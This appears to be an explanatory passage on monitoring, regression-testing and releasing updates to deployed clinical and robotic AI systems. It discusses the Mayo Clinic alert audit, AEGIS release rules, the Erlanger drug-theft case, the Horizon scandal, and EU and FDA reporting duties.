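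The maintainer should therefore repair the connection first. She can then recompute the features from the saved raw records and check whether the original model works again. If it does, she does not need to retrain it.

### Testing a repair on cases that already worked

A regression test reruns stored cases with known answers to check whether a change has broken anything that used to work. It is especially important for learned models, because retraining can alter the weight of every feature, including those unrelated to the fault.

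An updated model can score higher on average and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 stored cases and the new one on 920. The new model may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 40. Staff who knew the old model's weaknesses would not be watching for the 40 new errors, which might all come from one clinic. The maintainer should compare the two versions case by case and set error limits for each important group as well as for the total.

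*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, a system whose developers test every candidate version against a full benchmark before release, whether clinicians' feedback, a technical problem or cost prompted the change. This is sensible because a change meant only to save money can also alter the answers.

Regression tests can also reject a correct repair. If specialists have revised their threshold for calling an eye diseased, some stored answers are out of date, and a properly updated model will fail on those cases. Someone has to review the answers before using them again.

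After these tests, a gradual release limits the harm from any errors they missed. *Reconciling Allergy Information in the Electronic Health Record After a Drug Challenge* describes a three-stage rollout of a tool that finds outdated allergy entries. The developers first used invented patients to check the rules and the workflow. They then used real patient data in a separate copy of the record system, which discarded any changes the next day. Finally, they gave the tool to a pilot group of clinicians in the live system.

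Once the repair is live, the maintainer should confirm that the right cases have changed. A rise in thyroid alerts is encouraging, but the extra alerts could be for the wrong patients. She can rerun the saved cases that failed and check a random sample of new ones. She also needs a list of the patients the system missed during the fault, because they still need their overdue tests.

### Test cases sent through the live system

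Maintainers can also send invented cases with known answers through the live system every day. Adam Wright found the amiodarone fault in a similar way, but by accident, when test patients failed to trigger the alert during a demonstration. The table lists what daily tests would have done for some of the faults described earlier.

| Fault | Test case | Would the test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
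| The lead-testing alert stopped | A two-year-old with no lead test | Yes, within a day |
| Amiodarone received a new code | A patient on the drug for over a year | Only if the test record had the new code |
| The antiplatelet class became empty | A heart patient already taking aspirin | Yes, because an alert would appear |
| A varenicline nasal spray joined the list | A smoker who uses the spray for dry eyes | Only if someone had thought of the spray |
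| The eye clinic was too bright or dim | A clear stored photograph | No, because the test bypasses the camera |
| Specialists revised their definition of disease | A photograph with its old grade | No, because the expected answer is out of date |

The test cases need maintenance. The lead-testing alert covered children aged 23 to 29 months, so a test child with a fixed birth date would soon be too old for it. The test set must also include patients who should get no alert, or it will miss faults like the one that triggered a mammogram recommendation for a baby boy.

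Periodic tests can also miss an intermittent fault. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a test that sent one question an hour would have had only about an 18% chance per day of being misrouted at least once, assuming independent routing. The model might also have answered a misrouted question correctly, which would have hidden the fault.

Some systems also act on what they receive. A test image of a gun sent through a school's detector could bring the police unless the software recognised it as a test. But if the software skips the notification step for tests, a fault in that step will go unnoticed.

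### How the Mayo Clinic screened its alerts

Test cases work best when maintainers already know what each rule should do. A hospital with thousands of old alerts may first have to find out which ones are still useful. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how a team at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, did this with data from January to June 2023.

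In the screening stage, the team inventoried about 3,125 alerts, of which roughly 1,500 interrupted the user. Eleven of these accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The override rate was steady for eight of the 11 and had risen sharply for the other three.

To identify causes, the team ranked the alerts in two ways. The first ranking used only the number of overrides and sudden changes in frequency, so people could understand it without knowing the hospital's routines. The second also used the site, department and type of user. A panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and technical staff then reviewed the results. If the panel couldn't explain an alert, the team interviewed its builders and users.

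One such alert warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. It became much more frequent in April 2023 and came to account for almost 10% of overrides. The technical group found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software. The clinical group pointed out that around that time the hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. Infection-control staff had wanted the alert for their own surveillance, but a later change made it interrupt nurses as well. At the site with most of the overrides, many nurses were new and considered the task outside their role.

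A maintainer who checked only the code would have found nothing to repair. For the correction stage, the team recommended sending the alert silently to infection-control staff. This would spare nurses the alert, but the study reports no before-and-after figures, so the effect on patients' isolation is unknown.

Overrides are an imperfect measure of malfunction. Four of the eight steady alerts existed to meet regulatory requirements and may have worked as intended. The search started with overridden alerts, so it was poorly suited to finding alerts that had stopped appearing.

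### AEGIS and its four release decisions

The Mayo team relied on people's judgement to decide what to change. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, October 2026) instead proposes fixed rules for deciding whether a retrained medical model is fit for release. Farhad Abtahi, one of the researchers, told the Greek news site Newsbeast that most medical AI products are "locked" after approval, and that each improvement requires retraining and validation.

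AEGIS divides the data into three sets. It trains each new candidate model on a growing training set and tests every candidate on a fixed test set that is never used for training. It uses the newest batch of cases to check whether incoming data have changed, then adds that batch to the training set.

The researchers first tested AEGIS on a sepsis model, using records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital. They reserved 4,067 for the fixed test set. The software applied these main rules in order and stopped at the first that matched:

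| Decision | Main conditions in the sepsis test |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below the first model's 0.723 |
| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of monitored features have shifted |
| Approve | No earlier rule applies |

A separate alarm sounds if the model already in use performs badly on the newest batch or if more than 90% of features have shifted. "Reject" with an alarm means that the current model may be unsafe and no acceptable replacement exists, so a hospital would have to consider returning to standard care.

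The first six rounds used ordinary data from the same hospital, and all ended in approval. The researchers designed the later rounds to trigger particular decisions:

| Round | Situation | Sensitivity | Specificity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First model | 0.723 | 0.933 | Approve |
| 6 | Data from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Clean batch, contaminated training set | 0.702 | 0.950 | Clinical review |
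| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean batch | 0.824 | 0.856 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted data and answers | 0.428 | 0.999 | Reject, with alarm |

These rounds show that the software can produce every decision, as intended, but Afdideh and colleagues stress that such engineered tests don't show how well it detects unplanned changes.

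Some of the decisions are questionable. In round 8, the candidate's sensitivity was lower than in round 7 and 0.026 below the reference, so the stated rule would have sent it for review. The paper mentions a "gold-standard deferral" linked to the alarm, which apparently set this check aside. The paper argues that danger from the old model strengthens the case for releasing a new one. That may be true, but a hurried release is also most tempting under those conditions.

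In round 9, the candidate model would have given false alarms to 14.4% of patients without sepsis, up from 6.7% for the first model. AEGIS still approved the candidate without conditions because it compared the candidate's sensitivity with the first model's but only required specificity to stay above a low minimum. A regression test on the patients the first model correctly cleared would have shown the increase.

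A larger concern is that rejecting a model doesn't remove the bad data it was trained on. In the sepsis test, every batch was added to the training set regardless of the release decision, and by round 10 the corrupted batch made up 51% of the set. AEGIS rejected the resulting model, but the next round of training would have started with the same bad records. The general design calls for experts to review new data and excludes doubtful cases until someone resolves them. A hospital would need to enforce this review, or the fault could return in each new candidate model.

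The researchers also tested the drift detector on real differences between two hospitals. Its score separated batches from the two hospitals perfectly once each batch had at least 100 patients. At the chosen threshold of 30%, however, it detected none of the shifted batches of 100 patients, 11% of those of 200 and all of those of 500. It raised no false alarms in 100 unshifted batches of each size, though a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% is consistent with this. A clinic that sees 40 patients a day would need nearly 13 days to collect a batch of 500. Like other detectors that use only inputs, this one cannot detect a change in the correct answers.

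The second test used brain scans from 2,601 people and a model that outlines tumours. The Dice score measures how well two outlines overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a perfect match). AEGIS used only "approve" and "reject" here, and required each candidate to match the last approved model. It rejected the first two candidates, approved the next five as the score rose from 0.690 to 0.742, and rejected the last five, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723.

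All five of those later candidates scored above the minimum of 0.676, and a tolerance slightly above 0.019 would have allowed all five updates. Scores on incoming batches reached 0.931. The candidates seem to have improved on newer scans while getting worse on the fixed set, and which matters more depends on the patients the hospital now treats.

Neither test involved a live system. The sepsis model also used measurements from each patient's entire stay, including any taken after sepsis began, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would give early warning.

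### Updating a monitor after every outcome

A controlled release takes time, during which the old model remains in use or patients go without one. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, November 2026), a robotics study, tested the opposite approach, using software that predicts whether a robot is about to fail at a task and learns from every attempt.

The robots follow written instructions using vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into movements. The monitor reads the robot model's internal state and computes a risk score. Its main network stays fixed after training, and only the last layer, a set of weights θ, changes. After each attempt the software chooses the θ that minimises, apart from a small technical term,

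Σ ρ^(age of attempt) · (average squared error for that attempt) + a · (distance from the original weights)²

The outcome is 1 for failure and 0 for success. With ρ just below 1, older attempts count slightly less. The number a keeps the weights near their original values while there are few new outcomes.

The alarm threshold follows a separate rule, similar to the adaptive rule for conformal prediction. For a target of 10% false alarms, an alarm during a successful attempt raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. Failures leave it unchanged, because an alarm during a failure is correct. When the researchers adjusted the threshold after failures too, the monitor flagged 29% of failures in one set of simulated tasks, compared with 94% when they adjusted it only after successes.

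The AUC here measures how well the monitor separates failed attempts from successful ones at the same task. In simulations with changes in lighting, objects, camera position and wear, the updated monitor's AUC was 0.021 to 0.050 higher than that of an otherwise identical frozen monitor on four of five sets of tests. There was no clear difference on the fifth.

The gain was larger on 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, where the task or the robot's model changed without warning:

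| Monitor | Average AUC after the change |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.536 |
| Reset at the exact moment of the change | 0.613 |
| Retrained every 20 runs on all past data | 0.625 |
| Updated after every run | 0.656 |

The comparisons with resetting and retraining were exploratory. In the first ten runs after a change, the updated and frozen monitors both scored about 0.53. By runs 21 to 30, the updated monitor had reached 0.71, while the frozen one scored 0.51.

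When the task had not changed from training, learning made the monitor somewhat worse, with the updated version scoring 0.56 and the frozen one 0.62. False alarms also rose to between 19% and 37% of successful simulated attempts when lighting and objects changed together. The researchers tested the monitor by replaying recorded runs and had not yet tried it on a live robot.

### Speed and the risk of bad feedback

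The monitor needs an outcome after every attempt, and Jadhav and colleagues tested it with faulty outcomes. On the real recordings, reversing a random 20% of outcomes lowered the AUC by 0.036, losing half lowered it by 0.060, and delaying them by five runs lowered it by 0.021. The monitor would still have kept roughly half or more of its advantage over the frozen one. In the simulations, where that advantage was smaller, reversing 20% of outcomes made the monitor worse than the frozen one on two of the five sets.

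Systematic mistakes do not cancel out the way random ones partly do. If a sensor recorded every dropped glass as a success, the monitor would learn to ignore the signs that a glass was about to fall. The study did not test systematic mistakes, which resemble the faults in hospital records more closely than random ones do. An alarm that stops the robot can also hide whether the robot would have failed. In the study, simulated stops at about half of the alarms had little effect, but if the robot stopped at every alarm, its records would never show which alarms were false.

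A stronger anchor should limit the damage from wrong outcomes but also slow adaptation. On the real recordings, raising the anchor strength a from 10 to 100 cut the average gain over the frozen monitor from 0.121 to 0.043. The researchers did not test whether the stronger anchor helped when outcomes were wrong.

Continuous updating suits robots better than most clinics because a robot's success or failure is usually clear within seconds or minutes, while the eye clinic may wait a year for an outcome or never get one. Wrong updates in the robot study also affected only the warnings, whereas a wrong update to a model that recommends treatment could harm the next patient before anyone checks it.

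Undoing a bad update is also difficult. The robot monitor doesn't store individual attempts, which keeps it small and fast, but a maintainer who discovers a week of false outcomes can't remove them and refit the weights. With ρ at 0.999, an outcome still counts half as much after about 690 further attempts. Saving the weights every day would let her return to the last good version, and running the frozen monitor alongside the updated one would show her when their outputs began to differ.

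## Who must monitor and report failures after deployment

A maintainer can fix only the faults she knows about, and she often works for a vendor, not the organisation that uses the system. Operators see individual cases, while the deploying organisation, such as a hospital, holds the records of what happened to people afterwards. The vendor controls the model and its code.

Suppose the model in the eye clinic starts to miss one kind of damage in photographs from a new camera. The nurse sees every photograph and grade, but she doesn't know which patients she has wrongly sent home. The hospital that later treats those patients could find out by matching their diagnoses to the old grades. Only the vendor can retrain the model, but it has no diagnoses unless hospitals send them. The fault may last for years even if all three do their own work carefully, because none of them is responsible for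 passing the information on.

Agyei (2026) calls this kind of gap an "accountability vacuum" in *Beyond the algorithm*. Laws may well apply to the system, but nobody has clearly assigned the work of monitoring and correcting it, or the people responsible do it inconsistently.

In October 2026 the American Medical Association proposed a non-binding framework that bases accountability on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). In the example, the nurse has too little knowledge and control to carry much of the blame. The criteria are harder to apply to the hospital, which could know about the fault without being able to correct it, and to the vendor, which could correct the fault but might not know about it. A contract could help by requiring the hospital to send the vendor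 a sample of outcomes and the vendor to investigate them.

Operators may not have time for more checking, even if giving them the work looks like the cheapest solution. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that rushed clinicians, especially in poorly funded settings, cannot provide the careful oversight that current rules expect. He wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles, backed by training and continuing monitoring.

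### How much monitoring hospitals do

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) publicised a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live".

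That goes further than the finding allows. A study of how developers built and tested a model may leave out what the hospital did later, so an unreported mechanism may still exist. Evans (2026) notes that reporting guidelines for such studies are limited in how they cover clinicians' involvement, so researchers may have had no prompt to mention it. Yesil's article also doesn't identify the review or its rules for choosing studies, so readers can't judge whether the 12 are typical. Even if they were a random sample, finding no mechanism in 12 studies would be compatible with up to about 22% of all such studies reporting one.

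Researchers can avoid part of this problem by surveying hospitals directly. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of American hospitals were using AI imaging tools cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting and monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of 22 studies, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy and 51.4% had no protocol for assessing bias. A hospital that does not do its own assessment has to rely on the vendor's, and Epic reported much better figures for its first sepsis model than outside researchers found.

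Large teaching hospitals also vary in how they evaluate models. *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study that found three approaches. Some hospitals had explicit, thorough procedures, and others were adapting procedures from older decision-support software. In the rest, one person decided whether to use a model, without consistent requirements for evaluating it. In that last group, monitoring could stop when the person changes jobs.

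Monitoring practice is weak, perhaps partly because there are few tested methods to follow. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 sources on how to monitor clinical AI. About a third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and only one was a guideline.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* warns that a regulator's permission to sell a system is not sufficient evidence that it is safe or fair in a particular hospital. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The other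 devices may still be accurate, and an accuracy study may be enough for software that only measures something on a scan.

Some faults come to light after authorisation. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 were later recalled. These devices had 182 recalls in total, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists diagnostic or measurement errors as the most common cause. Like other incident counts, these figures cover only faults that someone noticed.

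### The missing fentanyl at Erlanger

Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, uses a program called Sentri7 to detect staff who steal drugs. Such programs compare what electronic medicine cabinets dispense with what patients' records show. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes a case that colleagues noticed first. Around 30 June 2025, they reported that a nurse anaesthetist was slurring his words and swaying on his feet with his eyes closed. He later admitted that since March he had been taking fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, left over from operations.

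The account comes from a Tennessee Board of Nursing order that the nurse signed to settle the case against him. According to the order, the hospital audited his records for those months and found about five times when Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs. It also found other mismatches between the drugs dispensed and those recorded as waste, which the software should have flagged.

The nurse said he took the drug once or twice a week at first and daily by June, which implies dozens of thefts. Most of them may have left no mismatch in the records. If a nurse records a leftover dose as discarded but keeps it, the records balance, and comparing them cannot reveal the theft. The hospital would need new information, such as tests of the liquid that staff hand in as waste.

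People have offered at least three explanations for the mismatches that Sentri7 missed:

- The nursing board's order describes the software as being in its "initial learning phase" at Erlanger. Kristy Drollinger, an executive at the vendor, Wolters Kluwer, told reporters that Sentri7 has no such phase, because the company trains it on nine to 12 months of past data when a new hospital installs it. She was not discussing Erlanger specifically.
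- Terri Vidals, who founded a company that works on drug theft, questioned whether the cause was user error, since detecting this kind of theft is among the software's most basic tasks.
- Jacob Smith, a pharmacist in charge of drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, has found such software effective in emergency rooms and intensive care but less so in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently.

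Smith's explanation would make this a case of distribution shift and call for a different fix from the other two. Better training for hospital staff might prevent user error, but only the vendor could adapt the model to operating rooms. The public record doesn't settle which explanation is right. The hospital declined to comment, and its spokesperson said its lawyers were debating "whether this is something we want to talk about at all". Wolters Kluwer declined to answer questions about Erlanger but said it remained confident in its software.

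The vendor, Wolters Kluwer, had promoted such tools as more thorough than human checks in *How AI software enhances 8 critical monitoring practices for drug diversion* (2024), which emphasises that they monitor every transaction instead of a random sample and analyse patterns in waste. But a program that examines every transaction can still fail to recognise a theft.

CBS News also describes a 2022 study whose main author worked for the software's previous owner. The researchers ran the software on two years of records from ten hospitals, and it found all 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs, often much sooner than people had. The test has the selective-labels problem because it included only thieves whom the hospitals had caught by other means, so it could not show how well the software finds those the hospitals miss.

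Hospitals must confidentially report stolen drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration, but they do not have to mention the software that failed to detect the theft. CBS News found that hospitals do not have to report malfunctions in this kind of software to anyone. The Erlanger case became public only because the state released its disciplinary orders. Up to 700 other hospitals may use the same product, and if it is less reliable in operating rooms, their staff have had no official warning.

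### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In the Horizon affair, the Post Office prosecuted some of the sub-postmasters who had complained to it. Sub-postmasters ran local post offices, the Post Office held the combined records, and Fujitsu supplied the accounting software that reported false shortfalls. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* explains that sub-postmasters who blamed the software could not prove it was at fault. Evidence to the public inquiry has since shown that the Post Office knew of bugs that would not be apparent to a sub-postmaster and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

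Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer was working properly before a court in England and Wales could rely on a statement the computer had produced. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office had supported the change during the Law Commission's consultation.

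Solicitors Journal cites the barrister Paul Marshall's argument that the change rested on the false beliefs that most computer errors are apparent to the operator and that most result from what the operator typed. Silent failures contradict the first belief, and the second leads people to suspect the operator who reports the problem.

General reliability is also weak evidence about a particular shortfall. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches use an accounting system. In one year, 20 branches suffer a real theft and the software reports a false shortfall at another 20. The software is right about 99.8% of the branches, but half of the people it implicates are innocent. A court needs to know the proportion who are innocent, and a presumption that the computer was working hides it.

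Defendants could in theory rebut the presumption that the computer was working, but the Post Office and its supplier held the evidence needed to do so. Jo Hamilton, a wrongly convicted sub-postmaster, told Computer Weekly (*Government calls for expert views on computer evidence*) that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working.

In January 2025, the government asked for views on the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* warns that requiring proof for every device could slow trials, because a fraud case may involve thousands of digital documents. It suggests that the law might treat text messages differently from evidence that software has generated. This distinction is reasonable because a phone only has to store a message accurately, whereas an account balance depends on every calculation behind it.

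The ministry also argues that the miscarriages of justice resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption would not stop people from misleading a court. But it accepts that a change could put more of the burden on whoever supplies the evidence. A prosecutor who had to show that Horizon was reliable would at least have had to ask Fujitsu about known bugs.

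Solicitors Journal still described the presumption as current law after the inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Some past cases also remain uncorrected. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that in June 2026 the Post Office was opposing appeals from people convicted while using Capture, an accounting program it introduced before Horizon. The Post Office's chairman said it was unclear how far those convictions had relied on evidence from Capture.

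### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "providers", who are usually the vendors, and "deployers", such as hospitals. The duties below apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and some tools for monitoring employees.

| Article | Who must do what | Who receives a report | Would a silent failure trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
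| 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override it and stop it | Nobody | No, though good design may make the failure visible |
| 26 | The deployer assigns competent people to oversee the system, monitors it and keeps its logs for at least six months | The provider and the authorities, if the deployer finds a serious incident or a risk to health, safety or rights | Only once the deployer finds it |
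| 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life | Nobody automatically | No, but the analysis could reveal one if the data include correct answers |
| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 if someone has died | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | Only once someone learns of the harm and a link to the system is at least reasonably likely |

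A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Disruptions of critical infrastructure and widespread breaches must be reported within two days. A model that sends hundreds of healthy people for needless eye examinations would probably not cause a serious incident, however long the fault lasted.

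Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) points out that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That would help in cases like the Thai nurses', who could not effectively override a rejection. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is less helpful to an eye clinic. If a patient's next screening is a year away, the clinic could lawfully delete the log of a wrong grade six months before anyone had a chance to discover the error, unless another law required the clinic to keep it.

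In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as monitoring employees, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so they will have little practical effect before those dates.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries. For these devices, Article 73 of the AI Act will add only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. The Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. This duty comes closest to covering a gradual silent failure because it doesn't depend on one dramatic case,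 but someone still has to recognise and count the incidents.

### Duties under FDA rules

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that FDA frameworks increasingly emphasise monitoring after deployment and controlled modification of AI devices. The binding duties are narrower.

| Subject | Who must report what, and to whom | Would a silent failure trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse events, hospitals | Within 10 working days, deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to go to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries go to the manufacturer | Only after a death or serious injury that staff connect with the device |
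| Adverse events, manufacturers | Within 30 days, deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred go to the FDA | Only once the manufacturer learns of it |
| Preauthorised changes | The manufacturer submits a plan to the FDA in advance and needs no new application for changes that follow it | No |
| Real-world performance | No general duty to report accuracy in use, though the FDA can order studies of particular devices | No |

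In urgent cases that need action to protect public health, the manufacturer's limit is five working days.

Suppose a hospital discovers that its eye model has missed damage in 30 patients, none of whom has lost any sight. The hospital may tell the FDA but doesn't have to, because hospitals aren't required to report malfunctions that have caused no serious injury. The manufacturer would have to report the malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause serious injury, but it has no access to the hospital's diagnoses. If one of the patients later goes blind and staff connect the blindness with the model's grade from the year before, the hospital must inform the manufacturer.

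A manufacturer must also review complaints about a device's performance and decide whether to investigate them. A nurse's complaint to the manufacturer therefore starts a formal process, but a comment she types into an override box may never leave the hospital.

The preauthorised plan, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan, describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. Fixed release rules like those in AEGIS could be part of such a plan. A plan could speed up repairs, for example by letting the manufacturer retrain a model for a new camera without another application. It doesn't speed up repairs of faults that nobody foresaw, and it doesn't help anyone find them.

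Many systems fall outside these rules. Cognizant notes that hospitals used Epic's sepsis model as decision-support software without FDA clearance, so only the hospitals' own governance applied to it. Outside researchers, rather than mandatory reports, revealed that the first version performed poorly.

### The cost of reporting more

A duty to report every error would overwhelm hospitals and regulators. At the two hospitals in Riyadh, doctors overrode about 4,500 drug alerts a day. If each report took one minute, their staff would spend 75 hours a day on reports, most of them about appropriate overrides.

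A more selective duty would require a report when a hospital's monitoring suggests that the error rate has passed an agreed limit. This could also produce many false reports. If 700 hospitals each ran a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate, they would send about 420 false reports a year even if the product worked well everywhere. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists which measures should trigger action as one of the questions researchers still need to answer.

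Pooled reports can reveal faults that no single hospital would recognise. If a fault harms one patient a year at each of 700 hospitals, every hospital sees one puzzling case, while a regulator that collected all the reports would see 700. The regulator could check whether several reports share a software version, camera or type of ward before asking anyone to investigate. It would miss some faults that affect only one hospital, so local audits would still be necessary.

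For that comparison, each report would need the input, the output and the system's version. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* also recommends recording the clinician's interpretation when the output materially affects care, but does not ask clinicians to document everything in self-defence. The software could fill in most of these fields automatically, and the clinician would then explain what was wrong.

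Hospitals also have legal reasons to stay silent, since a report could become evidence in a patient's lawsuit. Confidential reporting would reduce that risk, but other hospitals could not learn from secret reports. David Rastall, a neurologist and AI researcher at Johns Hopkins, told CBS News that errors should become public so they are not repeated elsewhere. A regulator could publish the affected versions and the fault without naming the hospital that reported it.

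The main burden on vendors may be waiting for the FDA's permission to update their tools. Rad AI's *Medical AI Is Already In Hospitals. Who Is Watching Its Safety?* describes a petition to replace repeated FDA review of updates to certain radiology tools with ongoing oversight. Patients could get fixes sooner, but they would depend more on hospitals to notice a bad update. If about half of hospitals don't assess accuracy, the FDA would first have to make sure someone was collecting the outcomes.
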